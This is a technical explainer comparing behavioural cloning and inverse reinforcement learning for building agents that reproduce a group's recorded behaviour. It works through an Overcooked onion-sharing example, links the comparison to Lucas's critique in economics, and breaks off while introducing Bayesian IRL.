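# Imitation learning versus inverse reinforcement learning for AI agents that reproduce group behaviour

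## What does it mean to reproduce a group's behaviour, and what are the two approaches?

Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are two ways to build an AI agent from records of what people did. In its simplest form, imitation learning trains an agent to do what the recorded people did in each situation. IRL infers what those people seem to have been trying to get, and the agent then pursues that. Researchers developed both methods mostly to teach machines skills, such as driving, from people who have them. Both can also produce an agent that behaves like a particular group. A group here is any set of people whose recorded behaviour a designer pools to train one agent, such as the members of a culture or the drivers of a city.

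*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies two cultural groups using a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen, each for a separate score. Chefs earn 10 points for each soup they deliver in a 60-second round. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions on the stove and collects the cooked soup in a bowl. The chef on the left has a short walk to the onions and the chef on the right has a long one, but the left-hand chef can leave an onion on a bridge between the two halves for the other to take. This takes time the left-hand chef could have spent on their own soup. As a simpler case, suppose a designer has recordings of many people from just one group playing on the left, and wants an agent that gives onions away as often as they did and in the same circumstances, and otherwise plays as they did.

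### The kitchen as a decision problem

The *state* is everything about the game at one moment that affects what can happen next: where the chefs stand, what they carry, what is in the pots and on the bridge, how many seconds remain, and whether the partner is calling for help. An *action* is what a player does at one step. *Mixture of personality improved spiking actor network for efficient multi-agent cooperation* lists six actions for a standard version of *Overcooked*: moving up, down, left or right, doing nothing, and interacting with an object. Sharing an onion is therefore a sequence of actions that ends with an interaction at the bridge. The *dynamics* are the rules for how actions change the state, and a *demonstration* is one person's recorded sequence of states and actions.

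A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ gives a numerical score to each action in each state, and the model of the person is that they try to make the total over time large. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of following a policy from a starting state $s_0$ as the average, over all the ways play might go, of the total

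$$r(s_0,a_0) + \beta\, r(s_1,a_1) + \beta^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots$$

Here $s_1$ and $a_1$ are the state and action one step later, and so on. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum matters because giving away an onion now lowers the giver's reward only when a soup comes out late.

The points on the screen are part of the rules of the game, not the reward function in this sense. A player who keeps giving onions away loses points, so the player is either making a mistake or values something besides points.

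### Copying and inferring

The first approach is supervised imitation, also called behavioural cloning. It uses recorded states and the actions people took in them to fit a policy that makes those actions probable. If the group's players were near the bridge, holding an onion while their partner called, on 100 occasions and gave the onion away on 20 of them, the cloned policy will give it away in that situation with a probability of about 0.2. The method doesn't require explaining why the players did this or assuming that they chose well.

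IRL instead looks for a reward function that would make the recorded play a good choice, given the dynamics. In the kitchen, that function might give a reward of 10 for a soup and an unknown reward $w$ for an onion left on the bridge. The agent then computes a policy that does well under this reward function. If the kitchen changes, it can compute another policy, which is called replanning. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe the contrast as learning "how" an expert solves a task versus asking "why" the expert behaves that way.

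The two approaches can produce different behaviour when the bridge is moved. Suppose the trip to the bridge is a single yes-or-no choice and takes time worth 3 points of soup. Suppose also that players are noisily rational, meaning that they take better actions exponentially more often but not always, and that each point of advantage multiplies the odds of an action by about 2.7. If players share one time in five, the odds are one to four, so $w$ is about 1.4 points less than the value of the time, or 1.6. If the bridge is then moved further away, so that the trip takes time worth 6 points, the agent that replans with $w = 1.6$ shares about one time in eighty. The cloned policy still shares one time in five if its input doesn't reflect the longer walk.

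Which of them is right depends on how the people decide when to help. If they were weighing the partner's need against their own soup, the replanning agent is closer to how they behave. If they instead help on every fifth call out of habit, however long the walk, the cloned policy predicts them correctly and the replanning agent, which relies on the inferred reward, does not.

### Five kinds of new condition

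An agent transfers if it predicts or acts correctly under conditions that differ from those of the demonstrations. "Different conditions" covers several things, though, and an agent that copes with one may fail at another. Five kinds need separate treatment:

1. Unseen states of the same task. The kitchen, the points and the partner are as before, but play reaches an arrangement that no recorded player faced, such as a full pot with an onion already waiting on the bridge.
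2. Changed dynamics or layout. The bridge moves, or the floor becomes slippery and some steps fail.
3. Changed costs or payoffs. A soup earns 20 points instead of 10, or the game charges a fee for each onion given away.
4. A different task. The players now load boxes onto vans, and one of them can lend the other a trolley.
5. Different partners. The chef on the right cooks more slowly, never calls for help, or returns favours.

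The standard argument for IRL is that a reward function can stay the same when the environment's dynamics change, even if the best way to pursue it changes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the point that a reward function is inherently more transferable than a policy, because even slight changes in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can affect the policy.

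That reasoning applies to the rest of the list only under extra conditions. When payoffs change, the inferred reward is useful only if it separates the points for soup from the value of helping, so that a designer can replace the 10 with a 20 and leave $w$ unchanged. A reward function that assigns one number to each arrangement of the kitchen does not allow this. For a different task, the reward must depend on features that both tasks share. For example, a reward based on whether helping saves the partner time but leaves the agent worse off could also apply on a loading dock, where a reward for "an onion on the bridge" would be meaningless.

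To the left-hand chef, the other chef's behaviour is part of the dynamics, so a new partner looks like a change in the dynamics. But unlike a physical feature such as a bridge, a partner can react to the agent, and people may care more about helping one person than another. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a kitchen where two of three chefs work each shift. Its experiments give each learning algorithm 1,000 demonstrations, either all from one pair of chefs or spread across all three pairs. The purpose is to separate what each chef wants from how that chef treats a given teammate, and recordings of a single pair show each chef with only one teammate.

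### Reproducing people is different from performing well

Most imitation research is about copying a good performer. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call the source of the demonstrations the "expert". They say the usual aim is to replicate the expert, not to do better, but they also describe methods that reduce the influence of demonstrations that look poor. Reducing that influence is a mistake when the agent is meant to stand in for a group. If one player in ten carries a fourth onion to a pot that is already full, a faithful agent makes the same useless trip about as often.

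An agent's performance is therefore limited evidence of how faithfully it reproduces a group's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm yields a policy that performs close to the expert on the expert's own unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. The proof guarantees a similar score but not similar behaviour. Two chefs can reach the same score when one gives onions away early in the round and the other late, and a designer who wants to reproduce a group cares which of them the agent resembles. The three-chef study measures performance and faithfulness separately. It measures performance by how well a chef fares when paired with the AI, and faithfulness by the divergence between the AI's action probabilities and those of a reference agent that has the true rewards.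 This divergence is zero only if the probabilities match.

Rawat and Rust point out that the best policy for a known reward function is generally deterministic, meaning that it takes the same action every time in a given state. An IRL agent that maximised the inferred reward exactly would therefore always share or never share in that state, and could not match a group that shares one time in five. Economists deal with this by assuming that people respond to circumstances the observer did not record, so choices that were definite for the person look random from outside. The exponential rule in the arithmetic above follows from this assumption under a standard choice of distribution for the unrecorded part. With or without this assumption, an IRL agent that is to reproduce people needs a model of their inconsistency as well as their values.

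### Where the two approaches came from

Accounts of behavioural cloning usually start with ALVINN, a small neural network for steering a van that Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described in 1988. It took in a camera image and range-finder readings and output a steering direction. It drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau explains in *ALVINN* that he trained this first version on 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the turn that would bring the vehicle to the road's centre seven metres ahead. It did not yet copy a human driver, though he planned to train it that way.

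Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that learned to steer from a human driver in about five minutes, then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the vehicle's limit. Pomerleau wanted the van to stay on the road. A competent driver seldom shows how to recover from drifting off centre, so the program added shifted copies of each image with corrected steering. It also replaced some of the stored examples at random, partly to keep the driver's momentary mistakes from accumulating in the training set. These steps make sense for safe driving, but they also make the network a less faithful copy of the particular person who drove.

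IRL came later, when Russell posed the problem in 1998. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell formulated it mathematically in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to use it to learn skilled behaviour from a demonstrator and to find out what a natural system is optimising. The second use is closer to the study of groups. They also found that many reward functions fit any given behaviour equally well, which has been a difficulty for the method ever since.

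### The parallel in economics, and Lucas's argument

Economists had by then been arguing over a similar choice for decades. Rawat and Rust, who survey both fields, distinguish reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour without inferring preferences, from structural models, which infer preferences on the assumption that people act rationally on them. They liken the first to imitation learning and the second to IRL. (Economists use "policy" for a government measure such as a tax. Here the word keeps its other meaning, a rule for choosing actions.)

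Their example is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over the years. Records of past purchases therefore contain little evidence about what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, and simulated the car market under other rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel made most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Because these outcomes are simulated, the example is better evidence of what questions a structural model can be used to study than of whether the answers are right.

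The classic argument for the structural approach comes from Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments at the time compared policies using large forecasting models, whose equations were fitted to past data. Lucas objected that these equations describe decisions people made under the rules then in force. People who decide well change their decisions when the rules change, so a new policy alters the equations used to predict its effect.

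One of Lucas's cases is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppliers see the price of their own product, but they cannot tell at once whether it has risen against other prices or whether all prices are rising. They produce more when the price beats their expectation. In a simple version, output follows

$$y_t = c\,\big[(p_t - p_{t-1}) - \pi\big] + \text{trend},$$

where $p_t$ is the price level (in logarithms, as is output $y_t$), $\pi$ is the average inflation that suppliers have come to expect, and $c$ is a positive constant. While $\pi$ holds steady, an economist will find that output reliably rises with inflation, and the fit may be excellent. But if the government raises inflation for good, and suppliers understand this, actual inflation and $\pi$ go up together, the bracket does not change on average, and output gains nothing.

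The errors can be large. Lucas also considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment, which other economists had analysed as if each change in it were permanent. Firms respond far more strongly to a credit they expect to end, because they bring purchases forward to claim it. With plausible figures, a credit that came often but never lasted had about seven times the effect of a permanent one. A credit that was absent for five years on average and then present for one had about 4.5 times the effect. Lucas cautioned that a more realistic treatment of delays would probably reduce the difference somewhat.

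Lucas argued that the old models' short-run forecasting success, which he did not dispute, is no evidence about what happens under new rules. The same applies to a cloned policy. Even if it matches held-out games from the original kitchen almost perfectly, a designer learns nothing from that test about how the policy will perform once the bridge moves.

This argument has limits. Rawat and Rust allow that reduced-form models can predict the effect of a change when the historical record contains enough similar variation. By the same reasoning, if a policy is cloned from games in fifty different layouts, with the layout as part of the state, its training data provide evidence about behaviour in a fifty-first. Lucas claimed only that structural models can predict behaviour when people understand the new rules and the forecaster shares their view of them. He saw no reason to trust either kind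 of forecast when a measure is erratic or works by fooling people. The argument is therefore stronger against summaries of behaviour than for any particular inferred preference. It also assumes that people re-optimise when their circumstances change, and a chef who helps out of habit may not.

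## What does supervised imitation learn, and when does it fail?

With $N$ recorded state-action pairs, supervised imitation makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by minimising

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Researchers call this quantity the cross-entropy or log loss. An action adds almost nothing to the loss if the policy gave it a probability near 1, and a lot if the probability was near 0. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, states the same objective for current systems, with the task and a history of observations as inputs.

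### The sense in which a clone is average

Take the state from the kitchen example in which players gave an onion away on 20 of 100 occasions. If the policy shares with probability $p$ in that state, its average loss there is

$$-0.2\log p - 0.8\log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.2/p = 0.8/(1-p)$, so $p = 0.2$. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.50 at that point, 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.93 at $p = 0.01$. The same holds for any number of actions. If $f(a \mid s)$ is the fraction of occasions on which the group took action $a$ in state $s$, the loss in that state is the entropy of $f$, which does not depend on the policy, plus a divergence between $f$ and $\pi$ that is zero only when they are equal. With enough data and a model flexible enough to fit each state separately, the cloned policy therefore matches the group's action frequencies in each state.

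The cloned policy averages over recorded decisions, so someone who is often near the bridge counts for more than someone who seldom goes there, and it blends people who differ. It reproduces how often people took each action rather than averaging the actions themselves. If half of a city's drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the policy goes left half the time. A model trained with squared error to output one steering angle would instead average the two angles and aim for the middle.

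For the same reason, the agent must sample its actions from the policy. If it always took the most probable action, it would never share an onion. Much of the older theory scores a policy by how often its action differs from the recorded one, and under that score a policy that never shares is the best deterministic choice in this state. The score is sensible when the agent is copying an expert who always does the same thing, but it is a poor measure of how well the agent copies a group.

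Besides needing no theory of people's motives, training never runs the policy, so it needs no simulator and no knowledge of the dynamics.

Supervised imitation needs an input that contains whatever people react to. If players share on every fifth call, a cloned policy that takes only the current state as input will share at random one time in five, which matches how often they share but not when. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in recordings of people operating simulated robots. Across 90 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the best predictor of a person's action was the observation from ten steps earlier, not the current one. If the current observation had contained everything the operators were responding to, the older one could not have been a better predictor.

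### How small errors grow

The loss measures errors in states that people reached, but once the agent acts for itself, it meets the states that its own actions lead to. Its first mistake can come from a model too simple to represent what people do or from too few demonstrations, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. Suppose the cloned policy puts an onion on a counter that no recorded player used. The resulting state is absent from the data, so training never penalised the policy for what it does there. Its next action is a guess from states that look similar, which makes another mistake more likely, and that mistake leads to a state even less like the recordings.

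In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to imitate a human driver in a kart racing game on a track that floats in space. Adding more of the driver's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained little evidence about how to recover. For *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrations came from a planning program, and the program trained on them often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from a distance, so the data had no examples of getting free.

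The classic bounds describe how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the cloned policy departs from the demonstrator, averaged over the states the demonstrator reaches, and let each of $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost is at most

$$T^2\epsilon.$$

The chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most $T\epsilon$, and one mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. Corrective feedback makes it possible to train the policy on states that it reaches itself. If its error rate in those states is $\epsilon$, the extra cost is at most

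$$uT\epsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. When the cost simply counts actions that differ from the demonstrator's, which is a natural choice for reproducing people, $u$ is at most 1.

With an error of 0.01 over 100 steps, the first bound is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$ mistakes. A 100-step run can't contain more than that, so the bound guarantees nothing. With $u = 1$, the second bound is one mistake.

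The first bound is a worst case. If the policy errs independently with probability 0.01 at each step while it stays on the demonstrator's path, it finishes a 100-step run without error with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In the other 63% of runs it leaves the path, and the damage depends on the task. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous prediction. At the same error rate, their formula gives about 29 wrong items in 100, compared with an average of one if the program received the correct previous item each time.

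### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

For years these bounds were the standard argument against cloning for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic penalty is not inherent in learning from recordings alone. They assume that the demonstrator is deterministic and that the model can represent the demonstrator's policy. With log loss and $n$ demonstrations, the cloned policy's expected total reward then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

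$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. If the model uses the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do, $\log|\Pi|$ need not grow with the length of the task. The number of demonstrations needed for a given shortfall then grows in proportion to $T$ when each step can earn a reward of up to 1. It does not grow at all when the total is fixed.

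The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. The cloned policy and the demonstrator pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. A method that makes this chance small on the demonstrator's runs therefore also makes it small on the cloned policy's runs.

The result concerns the error rate to expect after training. Because $n$ demonstrations limit the chance of a mistake anywhere in a run, the expected error per step is lower when runs are longer. This doesn't help a policy that already has a 1% error rate per step, which still completes only 37% of 100-step runs without a mistake.

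The group in the kitchen is not deterministic, though, since it shares one time in five. For random demonstrators, Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations may still have to grow with $T^2$, even if the learner can ask for corrections. That result concerns total reward, where a small error in probabilities is multiplied by a total that can be as large as $T$. Another of their results matters more to a designer who wants runs that resemble the group's. The squared Hellinger distance between the cloned policy's distribution of runs and the demonstrator's (a measure that is zero when the two are identical) is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. This bound also holds for random demonstrators, and $T$ does not appear in it. The probability of any event, such as a player giving away three onions in a round, therefore differs between the cloned policy and the demonstrator by at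 most the square root of the bound.

All of this depends on the model being able to represent what people do. It may be unable to if, for instance, the input leaves out some of the history. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learned policy's squared distance from the demonstrator can then exceed that of the best available policy by a factor that grows in proportion to $T$. This applies to every training objective that adds up losses step by step, including those that use corrections. Methods that avoid the problem exist in theory but are impractical to compute. This failure is probably the more serious risk for group behaviour, because designers seldom record everything that people respond to.

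Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder to imitate than the kitchen's six buttons. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that error can grow exponentially with the length of the task if the cloned policy is smooth and deterministic, even in systems that damp out disturbances. The same limit applies to IRL methods that learn only from the recordings and never interact with the environment, so it is not in itself a reason to infer rewards. Simchowitz et al. also proved that cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. A group's recordings may cover more states than an expert's, because ordinary people stray from the best course and have to get back.

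### Asking for corrections, and matching visits

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method from Ross and colleagues, collects the missing examples. It fits a policy to the demonstrations, runs that policy, and records the states it reaches. It then asks the demonstrator what they would do in each state, adds the answers to the data, fits a new policy to all the data, and repeats. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 new examples each, the policy never fell off the floating track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it travelled about 3,000 units on stages that averaged a little over 4,200, while plain cloning stopped improving as its data grew. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard way to reduce compounding errors.

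Whether corrections are worth collecting depends on whether one counts demonstrated runs or labelled states. Foster and colleagues found that corrections have no general advantage over cloning per demonstrated run, given a model that can represent the demonstrator and shares its parameters across steps. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted labelled states instead. They proved that, for deterministic demonstrators, a variant of DAgger needs fewer labels than cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from and a correction takes little more effort to collect than an ordinary recorded action. On several simulated control tasks, the variant matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

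When the agent imitates a group, it is less clear whom to ask. One person's answer is a single sample from the group's distribution of actions, so a designer needs answers from many people about each kind of state. People may also act differently in play from how they say they would, for example when an onion is on the wrong counter. If the designer asks them for the *right* action, their answers will make the agent more competent than the group.

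Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needs no further answers from anyone. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train a policy together with a classifier $D$, which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the policy and not from the recordings. Leaving out an optional bonus for randomness, the objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{people}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))].$$

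The classifier learns to distinguish human state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce pairs that the classifier labels as human. The classifier easily detects when the agent enters states that people never visit, so training pushes the policy back towards states that people do visit. However, the policy must run in the environment or a simulator throughout training. Ho and Ermon needed about as many steps as it takes to learn the task from its true reward.

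"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested its method, GAIL, on nine simulated control tasks with demonstrations from a trained program. When the task was to move a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning, which is supervised imitation, never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on the Reacher task.

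GAIL grew out of IRL, but it learns to match how often each state-action pair occurs in a run, not what people want. Only one policy produces a given set of these frequencies, because the number of visits to a pair divided by the number of visits to its state gives the probability of the action. A perfect match therefore reproduces the group's action frequencies, which cloning also aims to do. The classifier does not record preferences either. Once the match is perfect, its best estimate is one half for every pair that people produced, whether or not they liked the result. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the adversarial method so that it recovers a reward function usable under new dynamics.

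### Why neither remedy predicts a response to new costs

Suppose we add a fee to the game for each onion given away. Without the fee, two groups each share one time in five. One group weighs costs under the exponential rule described earlier, so each point of fee divides its odds of sharing by about 2.7. The other shares out of habit.

| Fee per onion | Sharing by the group that weighs costs | Sharing by the group with the habit |
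| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 20% | 20% |
| 1 point | 8% | 20% |
| 2 points | 3% | 20% |
| 3 points | 1% | 20% |

If the recordings come only from rounds without a fee, they look the same for both groups. Cloning and GAIL then produce the same policy for both, and so does DAgger, because its corrections also describe play without a fee. That policy must be wrong about at least one group once a fee is charged. A designer could ask people what they would do with a fee of 2 points, but that would mean collecting new data instead of predicting. IRL cannot distinguish the groups from these recordings either, and it gives an answer only because it assumes that people weigh costs.

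Imitation can also fail when the environment's dynamics change, because even unlimited recordings from one environment cannot establish what the demonstrator would do in states that occur only in another (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026, *Learning When to Stop*). The paper's algorithm compares several policies that all fit the recordings and stops the agent at the first state where they disagree. To choose those policies, it needs recordings of the states the demonstrator reached in the new environment, but not of the actions taken there. For simulating a group, stopping is more useful than a confident guess. But the algorithm's main guarantee assumes that the demonstrator follows the same policy in both environments, and a fee may change that policy.

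### Prediction from past variation

Cloning does much better if the fee has varied in the past. We can then include the fee $c$ as an input to the policy, $\pi(a \mid s, c)$. The policy that minimises the log loss now matches the group's action frequencies for each combination of state and fee. Suppose the recordings cover fees of 0, 1 and 3 points. The policy cloned from the first group shares 20%, 8% and 1% of the time at these fees, and the policy cloned from the second group shares 20% of the time at all three. For a fee of 2 points, which nobody has yet faced, a model that interpolates smoothly between the log-odds predicts about 3% for the first group and 20% for the second. Both predictions are correct, even though the model contains no theory of why people share.

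*ADAIL* (2020) shows how much the extra input can matter, though in a control task without people: keeping a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart. GAIL trained under varied forces failed when the force was reversed, because the demonstrated pushes now had the opposite effect. A version whose policy also received an estimate of the dynamics did as well in the reversed case as in the original. Replacing that estimate with random values made performance collapse.

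Even when fees vary in the data, the policy can mispredict how players respond to them. If the fee is missing from the input, the policy learns the average behaviour across all the fees in the data. If the organisers charged fees only when experienced players were in the kitchen, the policy will learn the effect of experience as an effect of the fee. The three recorded fees also provide little evidence about how players would behave at a fee of 20 points.

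The Danish car tax is a real case of too little variation. Rawat and Rust add that a model without preferences cannot measure whether a change leaves people better or worse off, even when it predicts their behaviour correctly. Lucas's tax credit illustrates a less obvious gap, in how long a change lasts. If every fee in the recordings lasted a single round, players may have put off sharing until the next round. A permanent fee gives them no reason to wait, so a policy cloned from those rounds could predict their response wrongly, even if the recordings include many fees of the same size.

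## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from an assumption about how people choose actions based on rewards. With that assumption, a designer can calculate how people would play under any proposed reward function, and then search for one whose predicted play matches the recordings. An IRL agent can use the same assumption to predict how people would respond to a fee that no recorded player faced.

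### From rewards to choice probabilities

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people's choices are noisily rational. In state $s$, they take each action $a$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the action, meaning its immediate reward plus the reward they can expect afterwards. The number $\sigma$ measures how inconsistent they are. When it is close to zero, they almost always take the best action, and when it is very large, they pick almost at random.

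Doubling $\sigma$ and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone can't determine both. Researchers often set $\sigma$ to 1, as the earlier examples did and the calculations below do.

The harder part is $Q$. The value of picking up an onion depends on what the player does with it later, and those later choices are noisy too. Rawat and Rust give the equations that deal with this:

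$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\sigma\big)$$

As before, $r$ is the reward function and $\beta$ makes later rewards count for less. The dynamics $p(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ before choosing an action. Substituting the first line into the second gives the *soft Bellman equation*, which defines the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The third line is the *softmax policy*.

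For a person who never erred, $V(s)$ would be the largest $Q(s,a)$. The logarithm of the sum is a softened version of that maximum. It comes to 3.05 when two actions are worth 3 and 0, and 3.69 when both are worth 3, so a state with two good options is worth more than a state with one.

If the round has a fixed length, the calculation runs backwards from the last second. There is no future reward at that point, so $Q$ equals $r$. That gives $V$ for the last second, which gives $Q$ for the second before it, and so on back to the start.

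### Maximum-entropy IRL as a loop

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) summarises a run by its *feature counts*, which in the kitchen might be the number of soups delivered, onions given away and steps walked. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng had already proposed looking for a policy whose average feature counts match the demonstrator's, but many policies satisfy this condition. Ziebart and colleagues pick the most random behaviour that matches, because it adds no preference beyond what the counts require.

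The exponential rule follows from that choice. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it by maximising the randomness of the policy while requiring each feature count to match. They use the standard technique of attaching a multiplier to each requirement. The solution is the three equations above, with the multipliers as the reward weights.

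The algorithm is a loop:

1. Guess the reward weights.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation to get the policy for that reward.
3. Follow the policy forward from the starting states and calculate how often it visits each state.
4. Compare those visits with the group's, adjust the weights, and return to step 2.

The adjustment follows the gradient of the log-likelihood $L$, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded behaviour:

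$$\nabla L(\theta) = \bar f_{\text{group}} - \sum_s D_\theta(s)\, f(s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\bar f_{\text{group}}$ gives the group's average feature counts, $f(s)$ gives the features of state $s$, and $D_\theta(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ under the current policy. If the group gives away more onions than the policy does, the weight on giving rises, and if the group walks fewer steps, the weight on steps falls. When the counts match, the gradient is zero and the loop stops.

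The simplest case has one decision. Suppose a group shares on 20% of trips when sharing takes two extra steps, and each step reduces the reward by 1 unit. The unknown is $w$, the value of sharing. The designer starts with $w = 0$ and raises it in each round by five times the gap between the group's sharing rate and the predicted rate.

| Round | Guess for $w$ | Predicted sharing | Gap to the group's 20% |
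| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 11.9% | 8.1 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.40 | 16.9% | 3.1 percentage points |
| 3 | 0.56 | 19.2% | 0.8 percentage points |
| 4 | 0.60 | 19.8% | 0.2 percentage points |

The guesses settle at 0.61. In a full game, each round of the loop would require planning the whole game again.

Maximising $L$ is equivalent to minimising the log loss of supervised imitation, because the dynamics add only a constant. The two methods therefore use the same objective but search different sets of policies. Supervised imitation can produce any policy the model can represent, while IRL is limited to policies that solve the soft Bellman equation for some reward of the chosen form.

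### One reward for 25 taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues developed their method to model a group. They collected 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles, and inferred a single reward function for all the drivers. Each of the more than 300,000 road segments was a state, and the features were 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The researchers assumed that the same weights applied to every trip, whatever the destination. A planner can use those weights to predict a route to any address, including one that no recorded driver visited.

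They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it the start and end of each. On average, its most probable route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route gave 72%, and two other IRL methods gave between 75% and 78%. Inferring the drivers' preferences therefore helped, though much of their behaviour was predictable from travel time alone. The comparison didn't include a cloned policy.

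On a road network, each turn has a certain result. When actions have uncertain results, the 2008 formula can go wrong, because it scores each path by taking the exponential of its reward and multiplying by the probability of the outcomes along it. Suppose one action gives a reward of 2 for certain, and another gives 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The formula predicts that people choose the second action 68% of the time, although its average reward is only 0.5. The soft Bellman equation averages over outcomes before taking the exponential, and predicts 18%. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend the later version, *maximum causal entropy* IRL, for uncertain environments. A kitchen where the partner may or may not pick up the onion is one such environment.

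### What one layout cannot settle

The table took the cost of a step as given, but the recordings don't contain it. If $k$ is the cost of a step, all that the group's behaviour establishes is

$$w - 2k = \ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39.$$

Suppose the designer removes the detour, so that sharing takes no extra steps. If each step reduces the reward by 0.5, then $w$ is −0.39 and predicted sharing rises to 40%. If each step reduces it by 1, $w$ is 0.61 and predicted sharing rises to 65%. The cloned policy, whose input does not include the detour, still predicts 20%.

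Both rewards fit the original recordings perfectly, and more recordings from the same layout would not help. Every share there requires two extra steps, so the number of extra steps is always twice the number of shares. The loop will still return an answer. If the designer starts both weights at zero and adjusts them at the same rate, it stops with a penalty of about 0.55 per step and predicts 43% sharing without the detour. Different starting weights would give a different prediction.

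A second layout could show which step penalty is right. If sharing took one extra step there, a penalty of 0.5 per step would imply 29% sharing and a penalty of 1 would imply 40%. The observed rate gives a second equation, this time for $w - k$, and subtracting the first layout's equation from it gives $k$. This assumes that $w$, $k$ and the players' inconsistency are the same in both layouts. Two unknowns can always be fitted to two rates, so testing whether people weigh steps in this way would take a third layout.

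With two layouts, a cloned policy could make exactly the same predictions in this one-step problem if it took the number of extra steps as an input, like the fee earlier. IRL is more useful when a change has consequences over many steps. If the bridge moves, the planner can compute from the dynamics how the move affects the timing of every later soup, while a cloned policy would have to learn those effects from examples.

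### Keeping several rewards in play

Bayesian IRL keeps all the rewards that fit instead of settling on one. The designer starts with a prior $p(r)$, which says how plausible each reward function is before seeing any data $\mathcal{D}$. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

$$p(r \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid r)\, p(r)$$

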